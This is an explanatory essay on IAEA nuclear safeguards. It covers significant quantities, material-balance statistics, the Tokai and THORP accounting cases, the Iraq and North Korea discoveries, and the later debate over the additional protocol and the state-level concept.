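NRC staff objected to several of the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs). The SQ for low-enriched uranium was only three times that for high-enriched uranium, even though no quantity of low-enriched uranium could go straight into a weapon. The staff thought that either the low-enriched figure was too low or the high-enriched figure was too high. They also doubted that the IAEA could meet the plutonium goal in any country with a reprocessing plant that handled 100 tonnes of fuel or more a year. And they worried that a goal of 8 kg would suggest that thefts of smaller amounts were tolerable.

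### Are the amounts too high?

The main technical criticism is that a competent weapons programme needs much less material than the IAEA assumes. Writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran and Christopher Paine argued that the direct-use values were not technically defensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. The Department of Energy's 4 kg figure also supports a reduction, though a smaller one.

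The IAEA's own definition of the SQ gives critics a strong argument. If a state could make a weapon from 4 kg of plutonium, the possibility of a weapon cannot be excluded at 4 kg, so the SQ should be 4 kg or less. Moore concludes that there is arguably a hole in the system if a state can divert enough for a weapon without the IAEA detecting it. He wants governments to recognise the hole, keep reviewing it, and change the values if the risk of leaving them alone becomes too great.

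Other critics object to how the values compare with one another. Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko argued in a 2016 article, which Moore cites, that the present values may leave some materials under-regulated while others get disproportionately tight accounting. On that view, better values might even save money, because inspectors could shift effort between materials.

The relative values matter most at 20 per cent enrichment, the line between indirect-use and direct-use uranium. Current power reactors mostly use fuel below 5 per cent, but many small reactor designs need uranium between 10 and 20 per cent (high-assay low-enriched uranium). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarises an article by five specialists who argued that this material can be used directly in weapons. If they are right, the IAEA classes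 some direct-use material as indirect-use. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, estimates that the new reactors need anywhere from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of this fuel. Ten tonnes enriched to just under 20 per cent now counts as about 27 SQs, with a one-year timeliness goal. If the line were at 10 per cent, the same fuel would count as about 80 SQs, with a one-month goal until it went into a reactor.

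The State Department proposed a 10 per cent line in 1977, though it was willing to accept 20. NRC staff preferred 20 because American domestic rules already used it and the cable gave no reason to depart from them. After the paper became public, Lyman called in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) for an urgent international review of small reactors that need this fuel. The US nuclear security agency was also planning to ask the National Academies to study the fuel's risks, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). The agency's head said that the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel all mattered, which suggests that a single percentage may be too crude.

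Defenders of the present values can say that the SQ is a planning figure for detecting a state making its first weapon, and that such a state would probably waste more material than an experienced one. This argument has some force against the factor of eight, which assumes considerable skill. It is weaker now that far more information about weapons is public than in 1977, and it is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's conversion times, which assume that the same inexperienced state has already built and tested everything.

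Cost is a more practical defence of the figures. The IAEA was small when it accepted them. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, an appendix that Stieff Research and Development wrote for the US Congress, lists 43 inspectors in the agency's operations division in March 1976 and a safeguards budget of about $6.4 million for that year. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often, at great expense to an agency that is chronically short of money. That may be an overestimate, since the interval between checks depends mainly on conversion time. But inspectors would have to examine more items to be confident of noticing a smaller loss, and sites with between 4 and 8 kg would need closer attention. At large plants, measurement error would be much larger than the lower figure anyway.

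The values also have political support. A British energy minister told Parliament in June 1990 that the IAEA's member states accepted the definition (Hansard, 1990). Although this agreement is not evidence that 8 kg is the right number, it does mean that governments have accepted inspections on this basis for decades, and Moore thinks the expense makes any change politically charged among them.

### Are the times too long?

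Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate that a prepared state could turn plutonium or high-enriched uranium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is therefore puzzled that the timeliness goal for this material is one month. A state that took metal the day after an inspection could have the parts ready well before the next one.

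In its cable, the State Department had asked for surveillance that could detect within a week the removal of unirradiated direct-use material. NRC staff doubted that the IAEA could achieve this under its agreements. The department also wanted assurance that no unreported material could enter or leave certain plants. The staff thought this would require inspectors to watch every relevant building continuously and search people and packages at the exits. States had negotiated for months in 1970 and 1971 to avoid that kind of inspection.

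Cochran's larger objection would apply even to a one-week goal. After detecting a diversion, the IAEA has to write a report, the Board has to meet, and the Security Council has to agree on a response. He argues that none of this can happen in ten days, or even in a month, so both the conversion time and the goal are too short for diplomacy to stop a state that already has the metal. The Board's vote on Iran in September 2026 came more than a year after inspectors had left the country.

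If Cochran is right, adjusting the goal will not fix the problem, because the danger comes from letting states hold separated plutonium and high-enriched uranium at all. The 1946 panel, which wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants, would have agreed. However, safeguards under paragraph 28 are also meant to deter, and a government may hold back if it expects exposure within a month, even if nobody could stop it by then. The table also uses worst-case assumptions, so a state that still has plants to build or test will need longer than the table allows. The IAEA calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify, so any estimate of how much the prospect of exposure deters is a guess.

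### What a disputed threshold can do

An inspectorate can use a threshold that everyone knows is partly arbitrary, as customs officers do with an allowance of 200 cigarettes. The SQ gives the IAEA one scale for plutonium, uranium and thorium, and a reason to visit one site monthly and another yearly. Because that reason is fixed in advance and the same for every state, a government that dislikes its inspection schedule cannot easily claim that someone invented the figure to harass it.

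The dispute does not affect the measurements either, because operators and inspectors record material in grams and kilograms. Twenty kilograms of plutonium is two and a half SQs by the IAEA's figure and five by the Department of Energy's. A neighbouring state that distrusts the IAEA's threshold can apply a stricter one to any figures it obtains.

A threshold does more harm when people assume that amounts below it don't matter. A state that took somewhat less than one SQ each year would stay under the quantity goal and still collect enough for a weapon. NRC staff raised this in 1978 and concluded that repeated small losses should never count as acceptable. The IAEA needs the SQ to decide how hard to look, but it should still ask the state to explain any smaller loss it finds.

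The scale must also rank stocks in roughly the right order. If all the values were too high by the same factor, inspectors would still go first to the most dangerous material, but less often than they should. An error at the 20 per cent line is worse, because it can lead them to put less dangerous material first. For timeliness purposes, 375 kg of uranium at 19.9 per cent gets one visit a year, while 125 kg at 20 per cent gets twelve, though it contains a third as much uranium-235.

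Specialists can argue about the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, because they agree on the physics around it. A gram is too little for a nuclear weapon and a tonne is enough for many, so the 8 kg figure is a choice within known bounds. A future Board could lower it without changing what inspectors measure. There are no agreed upper and lower bounds of this kind for the answers of a shared AI advisor.

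## The material balance and material unaccounted for

Inspectors compare the plutonium in a plant with the amount expected from its records, and the difference is the *material unaccounted for* (MUF). This comparison can show the loss of a single significant quantity (SQ) at a small plant but not at the largest plants, where inspectors also need other evidence.

### Drawing up a balance

The IAEA uses a plant's design information to divide it into material balance areas. Under the rules in the IAEA's glossary, the size of an area should reflect how accurately its balance can be drawn up, and a state can ask for a separate area around a process step that involves trade secrets. The IAEA also selects *key measurement points*, where the material is in a form that can be measured, such as the scale where drums arrive or the tank where liquid collects before it moves to the next building.

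The operator then records every *inventory change*. Most are receipts and shipments, but others are plutonium that a reactor produces, waste that the operator measures and discards, and material that decays into another element. Decay can matter a good deal. When the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) estimated the country's plutonium stock at 44.4 tonnes, it subtracted about 0.05 tonnes, or about six SQs, for decay.

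At the end of the period, usually a year, the operator takes a *physical inventory* by measuring or estimating everything in the area. The state sends the IAEA a list of this stock, reports of all the changes, and a summary that closes the balance with this equation:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Here "receipts" covers every increase and "shipments" every decrease, including waste and decay. The first three terms give the *book inventory*, the amount that should be in the area.

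Suppose a small plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium and has these figures for the year:

| Entry | Plutonium | Measurement error (one standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening stock | 120 kg | 0.4 kg |
| Receipts | 300 kg | 0.8 kg |
| Shipments | 310 kg | 0.8 kg |
| Closing stock | 109 kg | 0.5 kg |

The plant should have 110 kg left (120 + 300 − 310). It has 109 kg, so the MUF is 1 kg.

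The material balance works because plutonium does not appear or disappear inside a fuel plant, except through decay, which physicists can calculate. The same method could in principle work for anything else that behaves this way, possibly including hours of computer time.

### Why MUF is rarely zero

At most reactors the fuel stays in whole assemblies, which inspectors can count. The MUF there should be zero, and any other result means that somebody has made a mistake or an assembly is missing. At plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, operators instead have to weigh containers, take small samples and analyse them in a laboratory, and each step adds measurement error.

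Some of these errors are random and tend to cancel out over repeated measurements. Others are systematic. A miscalibrated scale, for example, will misweigh every drum in the same direction, so weighing more drums will not cancel the error.

Material also stays behind in pipes, filters and the corners of equipment. The IAEA calls this *hold-up*. Operators can recover some of it by cleaning, but some coats the inside of fixed pipes and comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Until they recover it, operators estimate the amount from models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements. Paragraph 32 of the IAEA's model agreement requires a state's accounting system to include procedures for evaluating "accumulations of unmeasured inventory and unmeasured losses".

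MUF can also be negative, which means the operator found more material than the books showed. If the operator is honest and the instruments are unbiased, MUF should be negative about half the time.

To judge whether a MUF is large, inspectors estimate its standard deviation, which the IAEA writes as σMUF. If the four errors in the table are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares:

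σMUF = √(0.4² + 0.8² + 0.8² + 0.5²) = √1.69 = 1.3 kg

If nothing has left the plant, the MUF will be within 1.3 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time and within 2.6 kg about 95 per cent of the time, so a MUF of 1 kg is not unusual.

Inspectors investigate when the MUF exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more real losses but also leads them to investigate more plants that have lost nothing. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold for a loss is 1.645 standard deviations, or 2.1 kg at this plant. At 1 per cent, it is 2.33 standard deviations, or 3.0 kg. A MUF of 2.5 kg would prompt an investigation under the first threshold but not the second.

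A real loss of exactly 2.1 kg would exceed the first threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For inspectors to be 95 per cent sure of detecting a loss, it must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations, or 4.3 kg, roughly half an SQ.

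The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability at about 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. Even so, if it tested 100 honest plants, it would expect about one to exceed the threshold. A MUF above the threshold is a reason to recheck the figures and ask the operator for an explanation, but it does not prove theft.

### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

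A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. Some large commercial plants can handle about 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Since spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium can pass through such a plant each year.

If the error on the whole balance is 1 per cent of this flow, the standard deviation is 80 kg, or ten SQs. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 132 kg. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, inspectors need it to be about 264 kg (3.3 × 80), or 33 SQs. The table gives their chance of noticing losses of different sizes, depending on how many false alarms they accept:

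| Chance of a false alarm | Threshold | Chance of noticing 8 kg | Chance of noticing 80 kg | Chance of noticing 264 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 132 kg | 6 per cent | 26 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 186 kg | 1.3 per cent | 9 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 247 kg | 0.14 per cent | 2 per cent | 58 per cent |

With any of these thresholds, a loss of one SQ barely changes the chance of an alarm. An inspector who used only the yearly balance would learn almost nothing about whether someone had taken enough plutonium for a weapon.

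The 1 per cent assumption matches the IAEA's expectation. Its glossary lists the standard deviations that plants should be able to achieve when closing a balance, based on operating experience in the 1970s. These are 1 per cent for plutonium at reprocessing plants, 0.5 per cent at plants that make plutonium fuel, 0.3 per cent at uranium fuel plants and 0.2 per cent at enrichment plants. The IAEA also publishes more recent target values, but these apply to single measurements, and estimating the error on a balance would require combining many of them.

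Cochran gives a slightly more favourable range for the inventory difference (another name for MUF) at reprocessing plants, 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, the smallest reliably detectable loss would still be 132 kg, or more than 16 SQs. Inspectors would need a standard deviation of about 0.03 per cent to detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence.

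The material balance can close much more tightly for part of a reprocessing plant than for the whole. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, by a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, warned that MUF would probably grow when the large plant at Rokkasho began operating. But according to 2007 figures that CNIC later reproduced, Rokkasho began the year with 737 kg of separated plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg in tests, and ended with 2,612 kg. Waste, decay and MUF together came to only about 6 kg, less than one SQ.

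However, this balance began only after the plant had separated the plutonium from the rest of the fuel, so it would not show a loss before that point. Plutonium is also much easier to measure in a pure solution or a can of powder than in a tank of dissolved spent fuel. The balance covers a test year with less than a quarter of the plutonium in the eight-tonne example, and Rokkasho has still not tested the method at full scale. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission expected the plant to be completed in fiscal year 2026 but to recover no plutonium that year.

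### Balancing the books more often

The yearly balance is insensitive because its error grows with the amount of material that has passed through. If the operator closed the balance every month, only about 667 kg would pass through between closings, and a 1 per cent error would be 6.7 kg. Inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg, which is under three SQs, compared with 33 for the yearly balance.

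The IAEA's version of this is *near-real-time accountancy*. The operator keeps detailed data on every item of nuclear material and every movement, including the error on each measurement, and gives the IAEA access almost immediately. This also speeds up detection. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within one month, so a yearly balance comes far too late.

The figure of 22 kg is optimistic for two reasons. An operator can't empty the whole plant every month, so staff have to estimate how much material is inside the equipment, which adds error. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. With 12 tests a year and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per test, a plant with no missing material would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one. To bring the yearly chance back to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold, and the smallest reliably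 detectable loss would rise to about 28 kg.

More frequent balances help much less against a slow loss. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove less than 700 g a month, and no single balance would show it. The IAEA does track the running total of MUF at each plant. If the monthly errors were all random, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year would be about 23 kg. The smallest detectable loss would then be about 76 kg, still more than nine SQs. If the errors came from one badly calibrated tank, they would not cancel, and the standard deviation would be back at 80 kg.

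### Checking figures that may be false

The calculations so far assume that the operator's records are honest. The IAEA distinguishes several ways a state could hide a removal, and each requires a different check.

A state could take material, record the remaining stock truthfully and hope that inspectors blame the shortfall on measurement error. The IAEA calls this *diversion into MUF*, and its glossary says the chance of detecting it is low at plants with a very large throughput. The state could also make the shortfall look smaller by recording some of the diverted plutonium as waste or as lost to decay, so inspectors have to verify these entries too.

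Alternatively, the state could falsify the reported stock. Suppose the operator of the small fuel plant removes 8 kg but still reports a closing stock of 109 kg. The operator's MUF stays at 1 kg and looks normal. If inspectors measure the stock themselves and find 101 kg, their MUF will be 9 kg, far more than measurement error can explain. This is why the IAEA takes its own measurements as well as auditing the operator's books.

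Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they take a random sample. The IAEA calculates the sample size with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, β is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing the diversion, and D is the number of items a diverter would have to empty. Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a diverter has to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors need to check 88 cans for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can, and 32 for a 50 per cent chance.

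A more careful diverter would take 40 g from each of the 200 cans. Every can in the sample would then be short, but only by 2 per cent, which a quick radiation check could miss. Inspectors therefore use quick tests on many items and send samples from a few to a laboratory for precise analysis.

After checking 88 cans, inspectors can seal the storeroom door to avoid a recount next month, provided there is no other way in. Some seals have a battery and a loop of optical fibre and record every opening. Simpler ones carry unique markings, so inspectors would notice if someone replaced a broken seal. Cameras record what happens in a room while inspectors are away, and radiation detectors in doorways can register plutonium passing through. The IAEA calls these measures *containment and surveillance*. Together with the original measurement, they provide *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record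 of where verified material is.

These measures also make it harder for a state to move material from one site to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA further guards against this "borrowing" by inspecting both sites at the same time.

Neither a broken seal nor a large MUF proves diversion. A worker may have knocked the seal off, or someone may have had to open the door in an emergency. The IAEA resolves the question by measuring the material again, which is easy with sealed cans but much less precise in a plant full of liquid.

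Specialists disagree about how much seals and cameras make up for weak balances. Cochran argues that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert an SQ in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. CNIC reports that the Japanese government has replied to concerns about MUF by pointing to surveillance and seals. Cochran's calculation concerns the balance, but a diverter would also have to get the plutonium past the cameras and detectors, so his estimate is probably too pessimistic where these cover every exit. Nobody can calculate the chance that every exit is covered as they would a standard deviation, so the assurance at a large plant depends partly on an engineering judgment about the building.

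### Tokai, 1977 to 2003

Japan's older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, started operating in 1977. On 28 January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. It had told the IAEA about the shortfall and denied that anyone had illicitly removed the material, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003).

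The shortfall was nearly 26 SQs, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported it as enough for 25 bombs. Dawn said officials had compared the 6,890 kg the plant had extracted with an initial estimate of how much plutonium the fuel would yield. Reactor operators can't weigh the plutonium in a spent fuel rod, so they calculate it, partly from how much power the reactor has generated. The 206 kg was not quite a MUF in the IAEA's sense, because it included any error in that estimate as well as losses and measurement errors at the plant.

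Waste was one source of the trouble. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003) reported that the IAEA had acknowledged that nobody had adequately measured the nuclear material going into waste storage. The agency agreed with Japan in 1996, when the plant had been running for 19 years, to take random samples of the highly radioactive liquid in the waste tanks.

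On 1 April 2003 the government reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the science ministry blamed a computational error for the original figure and ruled out any removal of plutonium from the plant. The original figure was about 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had extracted. The revised figure was about 0.9 per cent, which is close to the error the IAEA expects for a single balance at this kind of plant. Over 26 years, however, random errors should have partly cancelled out, so 0.9 per cent is still rather high.

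A government's correction to the figures for its own plant is weak evidence on its own. The IAEA gave this one more weight by saying it expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own independent data. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agency was still confident that nobody had diverted material from Tokai, according to UN News. Since 59 kg is more than seven SQs, this confidence can't have come from the overall balance alone and must have rested partly on the agency's inspections, seals and cameras.

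### THORP, 2004 to 2005

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England lost far more material than Tokai, in a much shorter time. A pipe broke inside a sealed, steel-lined cell, and 83,000 litres of dissolved spent fuel leaked onto the floor. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 SQs of plutonium (World Nuclear News, *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*). In a yearly balance at the eight-tonne plant, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, inspectors would detect a loss of this size only about 37 per cent of the time.

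The pipe led to an accountancy tank, where the plant measured the dissolved fuel. The tank hung from the roof on rods so that operators could weigh it. The designers had removed from the design the blocks that would have stopped it from swaying, and investigators think the movement eventually broke the pipe. The liquid leaked out before anyone could measure it. In the accounts, the loss first appeared as a *shipper/receiver difference*, the gap between what the sender says is in a batch and what the recipient measures.

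The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes what the staff knew and when. In July and August 2004 the shipper/receiver difference was slightly outside its normal range, but the safeguards staff were not concerned. In November 2004 and again in February 2005, samples from the cell's drainage pit contained uranium, and investigators found no sign that anyone had acted on them. In March 2005 the safeguards staff attributed a large discrepancy in the material balance to a mistake in a complicated calculation. They repeated the calculation in April and confirmed that 19 tonnes of uranium were missing, somewhat less than HSE's later figure. On 20 April a remote camera found the liquid on the floor of the cell.

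Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* says the leak began before 28 August 2004 and went undetected for about eight months. The plutonium was still mixed with highly radioactive waste, and the IAEA's timeliness goal for such material is three months. The delay is relevant to safeguards because the records already contained a warning in the summer of 2004, although THORP was in a nuclear-weapon state and nobody had much reason to suspect Britain of stealing plutonium for a bomb.

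The accounts still worked better than the alarm designed to detect leaks. The gauge in the drainage pit had given more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators had investigated only two. When the camera found the leak, the gauge still read normal because somebody had set its air supply too low. The IAEA keeps its false-alarm rate near 1 per cent because people stop responding to a warning that is usually wrong.

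The staff also distrusted the figures because they believed that THORP, as a new plant built to the highest standards, could not lose that much material, so a large discrepancy seemed more likely to be a paperwork error. HSE, as quoted by the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2007), criticised an "absence of a questioning attitude" towards the accountancy data. The staff's assumption had some basis, since corrections to the calculations had explained most of the Tokai shortfall two years earlier. They could have tested it by repeating the calculation and looking into the cell as soon as the difference left its normal range. If someone had been siphoning plutonium from the same pipe, the accounts would have looked much the same, and the staff would probably have blamed the paperwork then too.

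## Undeclared material and the return of judgment

The plutonium that leaked at THORP was in the plant's accounts, so a careful reader could have noticed that it was missing. If a state never tells the IAEA about a plant, inspectors have no accounts to check. That plant could make plutonium for several weapons while the accounts at every declared plant still balanced to within a few hundred grams. Any count leaves out what is never reported, and for about 20 years the IAEA largely accepted this limit. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea between 1991 and 1993 changed that, and governments chose remedies that brought back some of the judgment that counting was meant to avoid.

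### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its research reactors. In its statement for 1990, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material under its safeguards had "remained in peaceful nuclear activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for". After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and in 1991 they uncovered a secret weapons programme.

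Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* reports that Iraq had secretly worked on four ways of enriching uranium: gas centrifuges, lasers, chemical separation, and an electromagnetic method that separates the lighter isotope from the heavier one. It had also secretly separated a little plutonium in a laboratory. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had found the programme. Satellite images were a major source of the information that exposed it.

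The IAEA's statement for 1990 covered only material under safeguards, and for that material it was probably correct. Iraq had broken its agreement by leaving material and plants out of its declaration. Some of the secret work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, where inspectors checked the reactor fuel but had no routine reason to enter the buildings used for that work. The IAEA conceded in its statement for 1991 that, because its information and working practices were limited, a state could break its agreement without detection, particularly at undeclared sites.

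### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. In the initial report of all its nuclear material that it then had to give the IAEA, it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. That is about an eightieth of a significant quantity. Inspectors who only weighed the declared plutonium would have found nothing wrong.

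Laboratories also analysed samples that the inspectors took from the equipment and the waste. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several separations over more than one year. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

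The analysis therefore showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Examining the waste would have helped to settle this, and American satellite images pointed to an undeclared storage site for it. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, reported the discrepancy to the Board, which called access to additional information and locations "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

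Inspectors in North Korea had found two physical facts that could not both be true if the declaration was true, which is very different evidence from a shortfall in a material balance. They had to decide whether the laboratory results were reliable and whether any innocent explanation was left, but not why North Korea had separated the plutonium. They also relied on pictures from a government hostile to North Korea.

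### Correctness and completeness

After these cases the IAEA began to distinguish the *correctness* of a declaration (whether what the state declared is true) from its *completeness* (whether the state declared everything). Material accountancy is good at checking correctness. To check completeness, inspectors have to look for things that nobody has told them about.

The legal argument over whether they were entitled to do so lasted more than 20 years. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014), Laura Rockwood argues that they always were. She was the IAEA's senior lawyer for safeguards until 2013, so she was defending a position she had helped to build, but much in the record supports her. Paragraph 2 of the model agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters rejected a proposal that inspection should be "concerned solely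 with the material reported upon by the state concerned". In September 1991 the Board asked the IAEA to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, and in February 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's general right to make such checks.

The text was much weaker on methods, because the model agreement's detailed procedures mostly concern declared plants. Its main tool for inspecting other places is the *special inspection*, which the IAEA can request when it thinks the state's information is inadequate. Mayhew found that the agency had formally used this power only three times before 1992, always at declared sites. Valeri Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist Mayhew interviewed, compared the right to check completeness to a sleeping genie that Iraq had woken.

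In December 1993 the IAEA set up Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and the two years it had to produce proposals. The secretariat divided its proposals into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that needed new legal authority. In 1995 the Board let it proceed with the first group, which included evaluating all the information about a country together instead of plant by plant. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997 and which each state can choose to sign.

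A state with an additional protocol must report much more than its nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the buildings on its nuclear sites, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specified equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also report its uranium mines, which the model agreement had largely left out. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice, often 24 hours, under what the protocol calls *complementary access*.

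Inspectors can also take environmental samples there. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. If an enrichment plant has declared that it never enriches uranium above 5 per cent, a particle enriched to 40 per cent needs an explanation. The particle could have arrived on second-hand equipment, or the laboratory could have contaminated the sample. The IAEA checks for laboratory errors before it goes back to the state.

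Some governments asked why anyone should sign a protocol if the IAEA already had the right to verify completeness. Rockwood answers that the right comes from the safeguards agreement, but the tools in that agreement are few and confrontational. Inspectors can visit a workshop routinely under a protocol, but without one they may have to ask for a special inspection, which makes their suspicion public.

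### The broader conclusion

If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency concludes that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This is the *broader conclusion*, the strong verdict that 75 states received for 2025. The IAEA first drew one in 1999. According to Mayhew, a state's first broader conclusion usually takes between four and ten years, and the agency must renew it annually. By 2020 only Libya had lost it, for the year 2019.

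The broader conclusion also reduces how much counting the IAEA does, because the agency can then accept longer timeliness goals. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that burns low-enriched uranium. Once the IAEA judges that the country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can cut its inspections of the reactor from four a year to one.

Blix acknowledged in the 1990s that no system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared activities. Some critics concluded that the IAEA should not try to verify the absence of such activities at all. Others said it could follow up signs of secret work that came to its attention but could not go looking for them. Blix answered with the story of a man who searches for his key under a street lamp, rather than where he dropped it, because the light is better there.

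### Looking at the state as a whole

The secretariat began to use the term *state-level concept* in its report for 2004, to mean planning and evaluating safeguards for a state's nuclear activities as a whole. The older Safeguards Criteria set inspections by type of plant, so two states with the same reactor got the same inspections. Under the state-level concept, the secretariat writes a separate plan for each state.

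The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the agency makes these plans. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, analysts begin with an *acquisition path analysis*. They list the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, and break each route into steps. Then they choose inspections or other checks that could reveal each step.

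In the document's example, a state has declared a plant that converts uranium into other chemical forms and a small research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a secret workshop, put the targets in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a secret laboratory. Inspectors can look for the removal of uranium by checking the plant's accounts and for plutonium production by monitoring the reactor. To find the workshop or the laboratory, they need other evidence, such as satellite images, trade records, scientific papers or environmental samples.

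This method helps inspectors because the state has to hide every step. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing each of the four steps, the level the IAEA calls low. If the chances are independent, they will notice at least one step 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). But the IAEA can calculate such a probability only at declared plants, where it knows how many items there are and how many it checks. For undeclared activities, the secretariat said in 2014 that its plans would describe the necessary effort "in more general terms". Nobody can work out the chance of finding a laboratory without knowing whether it exists, how big it is or how well it is hidden.

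Analysts then adjust the plan using six *state-specific factors*:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the state's fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its national accounting system
- the IAEA's ability to use particular methods there, such as remote cameras
- the state's cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of working in the state

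Military alliances, regional conflicts and the character of the government are not on the list, which the secretariat describes as exhaustive. Even so, the plans can differ a great deal. In 2014 the 53 states with the most streamlined inspections held 75 per cent of all safeguarded material and took about half of the safeguards budget. Another 55 states, which had a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, held 2 per cent of the material and took more than 20 per cent of the budget, roughly 15 times as much per unit of material as the first group. Part of the gap is a fixed cost, because a country with very little material still needs some attention. But the second group also included Iran, which was under intensive inspection.

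### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

For several years hardly anyone objected to the state-level concept. Then, at the Board's meeting in June 2012, Russia and some other states began to question it. At that year's General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, the Russian delegation accused the secretariat of making decisions "behind closed doors".

Mayhew, who interviewed people from both sides, traces the quarrel partly to poor communication. In 2010 the head of the safeguards department called for a more customised approach in a speech that made an old practice sound new. Officials then gave the Board conflicting explanations of the terms they were using. Events had also made governments wary of how the IAEA used intelligence. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its obligations, largely on the basis of information from the United States.

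The critics feared that officials who looked at a country as a whole would end up judging its government. A reactor has the same fuel whoever runs the country, but an unfriendly analyst could interpret "cooperation" however they liked. Several developing countries worried that inspectors would mark them down for having less sophisticated accounting systems. Others suspected that the IAEA was trying to get the benefits of an additional protocol from states that had not signed one.

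Russia's ambassador Grigory Berdennikov made the sharpest objection to the use of intelligence in October 2014, when he said that the IAEA seemed to expect states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He warned that the secretariat could become a supranational body that collected and analysed intelligence. The worry was reasonable, because few states have satellites and spy agencies, and those that do will mostly pass on information about their rivals. Even if every item is true, the IAEA will hear more about some countries than about others.

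The secretariat had responded to the criticisms by then. It held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014 and issued its 2014 document that August. It replied that path analysis involves no judgment about whether a state intends to follow a path, and that the six factors are objective. It defined cooperation by things it could record, such as whether reports arrive on time, whether inspectors get visas and access, and how the state responds to questions. It said information from third parties was a very small part of what it used, compared with about 700,000 entries a year from states' own accounting reports. It also promised to check such information and to take any concern to the state first.

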